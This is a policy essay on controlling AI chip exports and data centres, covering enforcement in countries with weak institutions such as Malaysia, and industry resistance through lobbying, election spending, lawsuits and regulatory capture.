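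### Where the chips are

In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's known AI chip clusters, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. Germany, Japan and France, which have long been strong in scientific supercomputing, had very little. These shares are rough because Epoch AI's list covers only a minority of the world's AI computing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country, but a small server room counts as much as a huge campus.

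*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud services that sorts countries into three groups. A "Compute North" country has enough chips to develop AI, a "Compute South" country can mostly only run it, and a "Compute Desert" country has no meaningful capacity. A government in a Compute Desert has no AI data centre to inspect, tax or cut off, so most of these instruments don't apply there.

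The difficult cases are countries that host or trade many chips but don't make them. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The five have about 5.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, or 7–9% of the world total, by a DBS estimate in The Business Times' *‘Chilling effect’*. Chinese companies rent a good deal of it. People in the industry think about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts serves the Chinese market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. That would be 700 megawatts, whereas enough H100s to reach the American limit on rentals to Chinese companies draw about one. (Not all of the 700 megawatts runs AI chips.)

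Sales figures are a misleading guide to who holds the chips. Customers billed in Singapore provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, but goods shipped there accounted for less than 1%, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*.

Not all five countries have weak institutions. Singapore's government is among the most effective in the world. Braithwaite cites a study that placed Brazil in the early 1990s between South Korea, which built up its bureaucracy, and Zaire, whose rulers destroyed theirs. But all five countries depend on chips whose supply another government controls.

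### How economists adapt regulation to weak states

The French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont spent much of his later career studying how poor countries should regulate water, power and telephone companies. Antonio Estache and Liam Wren-Lewis survey this work in *Toward a Theory of Regulation for Developing Countries* (2009). They treat limited capacity, weak commitment and weak accountability as separate problems, because a remedy for one can make another worse.

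A simple payment rule shows why. Suppose a government pays a water company

payment = fixed sum + *s* × reported cost

If *s* is 1 and the fixed sum is zero, the government reimburses whatever the company spends. If *s* is 0, the company gets a fixed price and keeps anything it saves.

Fixed prices suit regulators with limited capacity better than full reimbursement does. Under full reimbursement, a company that spends $80 million but reports $100 million gains $20 million, and a regulator without accountants won't catch it. Under a fixed price, the company gains nothing by exaggerating its costs after the price is set.

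Where accountability is weak, reimbursing a company's costs can work better than paying it a fixed price, provided the accounts are reliable. Suppose the government sets a fixed price of $100 million and an official discovers that the company could do the work for $80 million. The company would pay up to $20 million to keep the official quiet. If the government reimbursed only actual costs, the company would have no such profit to protect.

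Weak commitment means nobody trusts the government to keep its promises. A company that shows it can operate for $80 million then expects the government to lower its price next year, so it has less reason to cut costs or invest. An independent regulator or an outside guarantee of the contract can help. But ministers who can't overrule a regulator also can't easily correct it if it becomes corrupt.

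The theory concerns prices, so it applies to AI infrastructure only by analogy. A government short of staff should regulate quantities that somebody already measures, such as chips and megawatts. If officials take bribes, it should leave them few decisions and publish the results. If it might give in when an investor threatens to leave, it should put part of the penalty outside its control, for example in a deposit held by an outside body. Two of the Gujarat experiments followed this logic. One assigned auditors by lottery, and the other took pollution charges from deposits.

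Sarah Mosedale's *Designing regulatory institutions* (2006), a policy brief from the University of Manchester's Centre on Regulation and Competition drawing on a working paper by A. Ogus, recommends fewer and simpler formal rules in corrupt systems. Western regulators have moved from detailed rules towards broad principles, which give officials more discretion, and corrupt officials can use that discretion to favour their friends. Mosedale also prefers administrative penalties to criminal trials where possible, because bribes get much larger once courts are involved.

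Mosedale is sceptical of licensing too. Officials have to examine every applicant, can demand a bribe from each one, and still have to look for traders who never applied. This is a good argument against making a host country with weak institutions license every chip buyer. But a later inspection can't bring back a chip that has gone to a smuggler, so somebody should check the buyer before the sale. The supplying country is better placed to do that, and the host can count the chips that arrive.

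### More partners instead of more force

Braithwaite starts from the fact that no government can enforce all its laws. In his general model, a regulator first tries persuasion, then imposes heavier and heavier penalties if a firm doesn't respond. Most firms comply early because they can see the penalties ahead, so the regulator can save its limited resources for the few that don't.

In Braithwaite's version for poor countries, the regulator begins by relying on the industry to regulate itself. If that fails, it enlists two outside partners, then two more, and so on. Partners can be professional bodies, non-governmental organisations (NGOs), international agencies or other governments. Braithwaite and Peter Drahos, who suggested the idea, had concluded from interviews that the big international accounting firms did more than any public body to regulate corporate fraud in developing economies.

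The owner of a Malaysian data centre might begin by declaring its chips and largest customers. If the declaration looked wrong, the ministry could ask the electricity supplier for meter readings and Nvidia for sales records. If doubts remained, it could bring in an outside auditor and the owner's bank. As a last resort, it could go to the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which can stop further deliveries.

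Braithwaite raises several objections to his own proposal. Firms take the early steps seriously only if they could eventually face a heavy penalty, which is expensive and hard for a weak state to impose. Poor countries have fewer NGOs, with less money. Inspectors in these countries may be able to check that a dangerous machine has a guard but not to judge a company's own safety plan. Poorly paid officials are also easier to bribe, and their power to decide when to escalate gives firms a reason to bribe them. Rod Rhodes, who commented on a draft, worried that such networks favour some interests and shut others out.

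The first objection matters less for AI chips, because the United States can impose the final penalty. After it blacklisted several companies linked to Megaspeed on 23 November, Malaysia promised to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve them. But the host country doesn't control when the United States uses this power or against whom.

The shortage of independent partners matters more. Hardly any NGO could count the chips in a data centre, so most partners would be companies that do business with the data centre. Nvidia, for example, requires its cloud partners to provide some customer information and limits their Chinese business to 49% of services. At a site with 10,000 H100s, 49% would be 4,900 chips, more than six times the American licensing limit.

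Braithwaite also observes that weak tax offices can tax things that don't move, such as land, fairly well. A data centre's building and grid connection are fixed in place too, but its chips can be moved. A weak government should therefore get more from electricity meters and building permits than from pursuing servers that have been moved.

### Hiring foreign customs inspectors

Governments have long used outsiders to replace weak officials in customs, an area close to chip smuggling. From the 1960s onwards, dozens of developing countries hired private companies to inspect imports before they left the exporting country. The inspectors reported each shipment's contents and value, so that a customs officer at home couldn't easily accept a bribe to record a lower value. In 1985 Indonesia went further and gave much of its customs service's work to SGS, a Swiss inspection company.

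In a cross-country study, *Integrity for Hire* (2008), Dean Yang found that import duty collections rose sharply after governments hired inspectors. Other tax revenue did not change much, so general economic growth probably doesn't explain the rise. Over the first five years of a typical programme, the extra duties came to about 2.6 times its cost. But Anson, Cadot and Olarreaga (2006) found mixed effects on fraud in Argentina, Indonesia and the Philippines.

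Yang's study of the Philippines, *Can Enforcement Backfire?* (2008), explains one way such a programme can fail. Shipments from certain countries had needed inspection only if worth at least $5,000, so importers could avoid it by splitting large orders. The government then lowered the minimum to $500. Yang compared imports from those countries with imports from unaffected countries, before and after the change.

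Importers used small shipments less, as the government had intended, but they sent more goods through export processing zones, duty-free areas that offered another way to avoid paying. Yang could not rule out that total avoidance had stayed the same. The shift was larger for products with high tariffs and large import volumes, which fits the idea that opening a new route has a fixed cost.

Chip smugglers can spread the cost of replacing a closed route over very valuable cargo. Suppose a new shell company, warehouse and set of false papers cost $1 million. This adds about 3% to the price of 1,000 chips at $30,000 each, but more than doubles the price of 20 chips. Closing one route would therefore stop small traders but only slightly raise costs for large ones.

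The same thing could happen to the American list of five countries. DBS expects some AI investment to move to places with fewer hurdles, and smugglers can move faster than investors. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list, but this will probably happen only after the trade has moved. The worldwide limit on rentals to Chinese companies reduces the incentive to relocate a data centre, but does not deter buyers who plan to re-export the chips.

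### Malaysia's permit rule

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, including chips that only pass through the country. Exporters must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The government could introduce the rule at once because it uses an existing law on strategic goods. At the border, customs officers can simply check whether a shipment has a permit.

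It covers only the way out, however. Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips, and data centres have not had to say who uses them. To notice that chips are missing, the government would need to know

chips that should be present = chips imported − chips exported with a permit − chips scrapped

If companies import 10,000 chips, scrap none and export 1,000 under permits, inspectors should find 9,000 still in the country. If smugglers take out another 500 labelled as ordinary computer parts, a full count would find only 8,500, but the permit records would still show 1,000 exports.

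Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister responsible, told Parliament on 1 December 2026, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He has asked the United States for a list of the buyers. That would help, but a Malaysian register of arriving chips would be better, because American sales records can miss resales that happen on the way.

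Malaysia's government plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the duty will cover only chips under American export controls, and that the government expects to present its data-centre bill in 2027. Foreign data centres that already rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies need an American licence by 17 February 2027, so Malaysia may not have its own disclosure law by then. Some operators that rent out space and power may also never learn who uses their tenants' machines.

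Weak commitment to enforcement may be a bigger problem than missing data. The ministry that issues the permits also promotes investment. Data-centre and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion of the RM350.4 billion in investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. On 10 November Johari said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left. A separate customs office would have less reason to wait for a foreign request, although these statements don't prove that officials were protecting an investor.

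### How the five governments responded

The new American rule gives these governments a reason to improve their export controls. When BIS reviews a licence application from one of the five countries, it considers how well that country's controls work and whether its officials cooperate, as National Law Review explains. The five governments' first responses varied widely.

| Country | Response in November and December 2026 | Main difficulty |
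|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | Promised to comply and asked for a list of buyers | No record of who imports chips |
| Singapore | Offered to help American officials carry out checks | Little information on chips sold there but shipped elsewhere |
| Thailand | Promised to scrutinise importers and act against re-exporters | Over 60 data centres open and about 30 under construction |
| Indonesia | Began a review and offered technical talks | Conflicting accounts of its Megaspeed investigation |
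| Brazil | Set up a task force to measure the effects | Local firms need licences that American subsidiaries don't |

The Business Times' *Indonesia assesses impact of new US chip controls on data centre investment* (2026) cites a report that Indonesian police had searched the office of Megaspeed's subsidiary at the FBI's request and found server racks but no AI chips, but the police said they had received the request and had not carried out any search. A researcher at CSIS Indonesia, quoted in CNA's *US AI chip export curbs*, suggested that the government start by using its own import data to see how many chips arrive and which data centres run them. That seems sensible because it needs no new law.

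Singapore shows that even honest and capable officials need foreign help. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, says the government knows exactly how companies use advanced chips in the country's data centres (The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Yet its investigation of Megaspeed, which began in February 2025, struggled for lack of such help. Officials learned only around June that BIS was interested in the same company. They also got very little information from Supermicro, the American server maker they believed had taken part in the transactions, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*.

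This is a problem for Braithwaite's proposal, which depends on partners sharing what they know. A poorer, less influential country would presumably have received even less information.

The new controls have also hurt honest buyers. Nvidia reportedly stopped authorising AI server orders for the four Southeast Asian countries while it worked out how to comply, according to The Thaiger's *Nvidia pauses AI server shipments to Thailand over US export rule*. The US government had not yet explained clearly how cloud companies should apply for licences.

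### Foreign enforcement and sovereignty

A country without good inspectors could let foreign ones in. Braithwaite gives the example of Indonesia using Australian officers stationed in the country to help against people smugglers. Singapore is working on something similar for chips. Wong says his government does not enforce American export controls but wants "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). The host keeps control over who enters and does not have to train its own specialists.

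BIS officers would look for chips going to China, not for unsafe data centres or local companies misusing AI. There are also few of them, and if the United States moved them elsewhere or changed its policy, the host country would be left with little capacity of its own.

American export controls also raise political objections. Antonelli (2026), in *Entre Washington e Pequim*, accepts the American security argument but objects that Brazil's freedom to decide on its own infrastructure now depends on a foreign power. Brazil's software association complains that the rule favours American subsidiaries over local companies, according to Exame's *Por que o Brasil entrou na lista dos EUA* (2026). A Malaysian opposition politician asked whether a trade agreement with Washington that includes a clause on aligning export controls could force Malaysia to act against China, its largest trading partner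 (Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*).

Countries with bargaining power can win easier terms for importing chips. The United Arab Emirates, an American defence partner, won licence-free chips for its government in July 2026. But the AI companies G42 and Core42 received approval for only 270 days, after which they must become "U.S. companies" or apply again, according to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026).

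Countries would give up less sovereignty to a regional agency, because each member would have a say in running it. The agency could also keep a shared register that tracks chips across borders. The seven companies that Washington blacklisted in the Megaspeed case were spread over Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, so three national registers might each have shown only part of a chip's journey. Five Caribbean states already share telecommunications experts through a regional agency.

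Southeast Asian governments do not yet carry out joint inspections. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, wants them to take the much smaller step of adopting a common position in talks with Washington (Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026)). These governments also compete for the same data centres, so each has a reason to be lenient while its neighbours are strict.

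I think the most workable arrangement divides the job between the supplying country and the host. The supplying country licenses buyers and can run location checks from abroad, since neither task needs a capable host. The host keeps a register, reads electricity meters and lets a foreign or regional team count a random sample of chips. Whistleblower rewards and lawsuits would be a poor choice where courts are slow or corrupt. This arrangement still leaves the rental problem largely unsolved, because somebody has to find out who the customers really are.

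### What evidence would settle the question

National scores for regulatory capacity are not enough to determine which instruments will work in a country with weak institutions. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) shows that a country such as Jordan can have a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy while people at home have no practical way to complain. The paper also cites a comparison of seven AI readiness indexes, which found average correlations of only 33–47%, so a researcher could change which countries count as weak by choosing a different index.

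Researchers could use trade data to test whether the American list stops smuggling or just moves it. Epoch AI updated its database of AI chip imports on 12 November 2026, a week before the rule took effect, which gives them a baseline. They could use Yang's method to compare later imports in the five listed countries with those of their neighbours. A fall in Malaysia matched by a rise in Vietnam would suggest that the trade had moved. But Nvidia's pause in shipments will make the early results harder to interpret, and legitimate investment would account for some of any rise.

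A field experiment could test whether surprise inspections prevent more chips from going missing than self-declarations do. Malaysia has approved 117 data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. The government could randomly choose half of them for surprise chip counts by an outside team and let the others file their own declarations. After a year, the team would count the chips at every site. If chips were missing at 30% of the self-declaring sites and 10% of the inspected sites, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 10% and 5%, the chance would be below 20%. Some of the projects are still under construction, so the actual sample would be smaller, and Thailand or Indonesia might have to join to make the experiment informative.

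The researchers should also record what happened each time a count found chips missing, including how long the government took to impose a penalty and whether the company paid it. If surprise counts found missing chips but companies didn't pay the penalties, Malaysia would need deposits or foreign penalties more than it needed better inspectors.

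## Which instruments survive resistance from firms

Weak institutions limit what a government can do, but AI and chip companies can also defeat a capable government. Recently, they have had the most success when a few people could decide the matter in private or when their opponent could not afford to keep fighting. They have had much less success once a large group of legislators from both parties had committed to a position.

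### Lobbying against the Gain AI Act

The Gain AI Act would have made Nvidia and AMD offer powerful chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under arms embargoes. In late 2025 its supporters tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, but congressional leaders left it out. Nvidia and the White House had lobbied against the act, which Nvidia said was unnecessary because the company would not deprive American customers of chips. Microsoft and Amazon supported the act, which would have protected their own supply, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia scores lobbying win as US Congress rejects chip export bill*.

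The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Nvidia earned $5 million in revenue about every twelve minutes in fiscal 2026. Money alone can't explain the result, because Microsoft and Amazon are rich too. Nvidia had the easier task because it only had to stop a measure that leaders in both houses had to agree to.

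This advantage helps anyone trying to block a measure, so it can work against the industry. MeriTalk's *NDAA Drops AI Moratorium, TMF Renewal, but Packs Major Cyber Provisions* reports that the same defence bill also left out a proposal to override state AI laws, even though President Trump supported the proposal.

### What election money bought

Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light regulation of AI, spent heavily on the November 2026 elections. Its donors include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

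Published totals for the network differ because they measure different things. It announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report, describes the $140 million as commitments, and Brockman later backed out of a planned $25 million donation. The main committee had received about $76 million by 14 October and paid out $52 million, according to Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028*. Of that $52 million, $47 million went to other committees, so adding these transfers to what those committees then spent counts the same money twice.

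The network spent at least $54 million, according to Bloomberg's post-election total, which is probably the best estimate. Of that, $27.4 million went to primaries (UA.News, *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*) and $7.4 million to general-election races by 26 October (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Late advertising and state races may explain much of the remaining $19 million. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger figure, $250 million, which includes the cryptocurrency industry's committees.

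Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, with two races still undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First, a rival network backed by the AI developer Anthropic, wants stricter regulation. It spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a committee can raise its own by backing candidates who would have won anyway. White found that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) analysed federal filings a week before the vote and found that only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

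Leading the Future's best-known success was the defeat in June of Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who wrote New York's AI safety law. The network spent $8 million against him and won, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman withdrew his second donation after OpenAI employees protested about the race. In Florida, the network spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

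The money may have more effect as a threat. A legislator who saw what happened to Bores might decide not to propose a bill, and that would not show up in election results.

### Lawsuits

A company that sues can get its way without a court ruling, as the developer did against Hill County's moratorium in Texas. In September 2025 Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for a large data centre, and the developer and landowners sued. The township settled within weeks and let the project proceed in return for about $14 million for local purposes. Small local governments can seldom pay for years of litigation, so a state that wants them to use their planning powers should offer to defend them in court.

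Federal export controls are much harder to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the general law under which companies sue agencies for unreasonable decisions. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the Entity List entry of Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company. The company had to show that officials had violated a clear and specific command in the statute. A company challenging the November 2026 limit on renting computing power to Chinese firms would probably face the same demanding test. The drawback of the exemption is that outside groups cannot use that law to sue BIS when it fails to act.

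Companies could also argue that rules on compute violate free speech. In 1999 an appeals court panel held that export rules on encryption software violated free speech, because programmers express ideas in source code. The court withdrew that decision so it could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules first. A developer might make a similar argument against a ban on publishing a model's weights. The argument is much weaker against a limit on chip sales, since a chip doesn't express anything.

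Reporting duties fall in between. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that California probably could not make social media companies explain how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation. Courts are more willing to let a government demand plain commercial facts. A duty to report how many chips a site holds is therefore more likely to survive a legal challenge than a duty to publish an opinion on whether a model is dangerous.

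### Secrecy and relocation

Researchers at the University of Mary Washington reported in 2025 that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities they studied had signed confidentiality agreements connected with data centres. The officials who sign these agreements know the details, but residents and other agencies may learn them too late to object. In 2021, the city of The Dalles, Oregon, went to court to keep Google's water use from a newspaper. It gave up the following year, and the records showed that Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water.

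A tax on electricity is less vulnerable to secrecy because the tax office has its own legal right to the supplier's figures. A legislature could give a safety regulator the same right to information about power and chips, even if the company and the town have agreed to keep it secret.

A company can also avoid a local regulator by building outside its jurisdiction. In August 2025 Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of a planned data centre, Project Blue. The vote led the developer to switch to a cooling system that needs much less water, but it did not stop the project. The developer decided to build outside the city limits and won state approval for its power contract in December.

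Export limits are harder for firms to escape by moving, because they apply to the chips themselves. A data centre that leaves Malaysia for Vietnam still needs chips from Nvidia or one of its few competitors. This holds only while those competitors are mostly American or depend on suppliers that the United States can influence.

### Telling advice from capture

Regulators need technical information that only firms have, so contact between them is not evidence of capture. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should say what policy would have served the public, then show that the actual policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted and that the industry deliberately caused the shift.

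Research on AI has described how companies influence policy, but it hasn't measured how often they change a rule. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen described companies influencing which problems governments consider, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and nine mentioned control over information. The interviews help show where to look for regulatory capture.

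The conditions on Nvidia's H200 sales to China are a useful test case. In early 2026 the Commerce Department shared a draft of the conditions with Nvidia, which asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps two other Chinese companies for comments. Nvidia's lawyer, Tim Teter, then joined a call with US agencies to present the Chinese companies' position. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) takes this account from a House committee's summary of Teter's testimony. The department replied that discussing proposed conditions with licence applicants is longstanding practice.

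That defence is partly fair, because an applicant may know that a condition is impossible to meet. But the Chinese buyers were the companies the conditions were supposed to restrain. It isn't clear whether the department adopted any of their changes, so nobody can yet apply the second part of Carpenter's test. Publishing the draft conditions alongside the final ones would make that possible.

The earlier decision to allow the sales comes closer to capture. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought Trump agreed with the export regime they were preparing, according to US officials in Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks*. Then Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called Trump and recommended the sales, and months of planning came to nothing. This fits the second and third parts of the test reasonably well. The first part depends on whether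 the controls serve the public, which is disputed, and Trump had economic reasons of his own. The episode shows strong influence, but the evidence doesn't establish capture.

### How Nvidia lost in late 2026

In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD tried to repeat their success of the previous year. They asked the administration to press Congress to drop the AI Overwatch Act from the new defence bill, and they sought changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*.

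Two events in November weakened their position. Democrats won both houses of Congress, in part by opposing the AI industry and data centres, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Then Jensen Huang admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer under investigation for smuggling. American officials suspect her of links to Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. He resigned on 12 November. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value, and its board reinstated him 11 days later under pressure from Trump, according to Prothom Alo's *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*.

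On 3 December Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips. He had long denied this (WKYU, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He still did not believe that Megaspeed had diverted any (Los Angeles Times, *'I need to be more careful'*, 2026), and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. But he said Nvidia had become suspicious when Megaspeed would not let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes.

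Teter's testimony also makes Nvidia's own sanctions look less effective. He said he might not have told customers in Southeast Asia about an October 2025 decision to block sales to Megaspeed, so some of them may have kept selling Megaspeed equipment containing Nvidia chips.

Shortly before the hearing began, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put the AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts in the defence bill. Eastland reported that negotiators expected to release the text within days. As of 5 December there was no published text and no final vote, so none of the three is law. Their chances look good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century and the White House has signalled support for some of the measures. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate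 who gave at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing, apparently before news of Scott's approval. European leaders are still urging the United States to drop the controls on chipmaking tools.

### Can a rule that needed a scandal last?

These bills had support before the scandal. Roll Call reported that a House committee approved the AI Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, and according to The Korea Times, the Senate's version of the defence bill contained all three measures before the scandal became public. The scandal and the election mainly made it politically harder for the White House to keep helping Nvidia. The bills therefore have a somewhat better foundation than public anger alone.

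Some laws passed after financial scandals have lasted better than others. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, weeks after WorldCom disclosed its accounting fraud, and most of it remains in force. After the 2008 crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act put banks with more than $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. In 2018, when the crisis had faded from public attention, Congress raised that threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion in assets, when it failed in 2023.

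The political scientist Eric Patashnik argues in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) that reforms last when they create groups with something to lose from repeal. The chip bills might create such groups among firms that run location checks or audit data centres. American cloud companies could also support the bills, as Microsoft and Amazon supported the Gain AI Act, but tracking rules might make it harder for Microsoft and OpenAI to build data centres abroad. The main ban in the AI Overwatch Act needs to last only 18 months. If Trump signs the act this month, Nvidia could be free to seek sales of the banned chips again by mid-2028.

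### Which rules are hardest to undo

A statute is much harder to reverse than an executive measure such as the AI Diffusion Rule or the 2023 order on AI reporting. Repealing one requires the approval of both houses of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate. The difficulty of passing legislation helped Nvidia block the Gain AI Act, but it would also make new chip laws hard for Nvidia to repeal. A bill on Chinese cars takes the same approach and would turn a Commerce Department rule into law (Business Today, *US lawmakers move to block Chinese automakers from roads until 2042*).

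Slow technologies need this protection most. Secure meters that count a chip's operations are unlikely to be widespread before 2032, so a rule requiring them would have to survive for about six years. If its chance of reversal each year is *r*, its chance of lasting that long is

(1 − *r*)⁶

That comes to 12% if *r* is 30%, and 74% if *r* is 5%. Nobody knows the real rates, but a chip company deciding whether to pay for a meter will make a similar guess.

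Statutes can still leave officials a great deal of discretion. Asking what happens if officials do nothing is a good way to judge how much, since their inaction is often all that companies need.

| Instrument | Result if officials do nothing |
|---|---|
| Export licence for a chip | The exporter may not ship it |
| New York's halt on permits | The developer waits |
| Virginia's electricity tax | The supplier still adds it to the bill |
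| Entity List | A newly discovered smuggler can keep buying many goods |
| Texas's review of direct links to power stations | The plan counts as approved |
| Proposed rewards for whistleblowers | The report leads nowhere |

Under the first three, the firm bears the burden of delay. They are harder for a company to defeat quietly, because someone has to make a recorded decision in its favour. BIS, by contrast, paused its additions to the Entity List without having to announce a change of policy.

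Unlike these continuing duties, permits give a regulator the most bargaining power just before it approves a project. The permitting law that Trump signed on 3 December makes this timing more important for federal permits. It limits the government's ability to revoke an earlier administration's approvals and gives opponents 150 days to challenge a permit in court, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026). It also restricts who can sue (Associated Press, *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, 2026). A federal agency that wants yearly chip counts from a data centre should therefore require them in the original permit.

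A duty that needs a company's help every day fails if the company stops helping. Location checks, for example, stop working if the chips' owner removes the software or Nvidia stops maintaining it. The regulator can reduce this risk by making compliance a condition for getting something the company will need again. Chips age quickly, so owners have a reason to keep cooperating if their data centres must pass the checks before receiving the next generation.

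### How several checks can fail together

Governments often answer doubts about one instrument by adding another. Suppose each of three checks catches 40% of breaches. If the checks are independent, all three miss a breach with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so together they catch

1 − 0.6³ ≈ 78%

But if all three checks rely on the same firm's data, they may all catch the same breaches. In that case, they catch only 40% of breaches together, and the second and third checks add paperwork without finding any more.

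Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose the firm falsifies its data in half of all breaches, and no check can detect those. To catch 40% overall, each check must catch 80% of the other half. The three together then catch

0.5 × (1 − 0.2³) ≈ 50%

This could easily happen with AI chips. A location check might use Nvidia's software, an auditor might start from Nvidia's list of chips, and BIS might ask Nvidia for its sales records. A mistake or a lie in the company's records could then mislead all three. A better combination would be the electricity supplier's meter readings, customs records of arriving chips, and a physical count by a team that the owner did not choose. An employee's report would add a fourth source.

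Checks that use separate data can still depend on the same official, so a government needs to separate the people who can act as well as the sources of data. The Commerce Department would receive the location alerts, decide on the licences and judge the whistleblowers' reports, so a company that persuaded one cabinet secretary could weaken all three checks. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring that serious alerts also go to the Justice Department and congressional committees. State rules have a different weakness, because a single federal law could override audit duties in every state.

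### What would settle the question

A comparison of how long statutes and executive rules last should follow similar restrictions in both forms, because legislators tend to pass laws only on matters with wide support, which would otherwise skew the result. Congress may soon make this possible with the AI Overwatch Act, which would restrict remote access by statute. The November rule on renting chips to Chinese companies is an executive measure. If the act passes, researchers could record every waiver, suspension and change to each over several years, along with the company meetings that preceded them. The first test may come soon, because Trump is due to host China's president, Xi Jinping, in Miami this month, and BIS suspended an earlier rule on Chinese subsidiaries during trade talks.

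Testing whether the checks fail together would take less time. A government could arrange 100 mock diversions with the cooperation of some data-centre owners, moving chips or creating false customers without telling the people who run the checks. If each of three checks found 40 of the diversions, together they would find about 78 if their failures were independent, but only 40 if they all missed the same cases. The government could then drop any check that found almost nothing the others missed, and spend the money on a source of information that the firms don't control.
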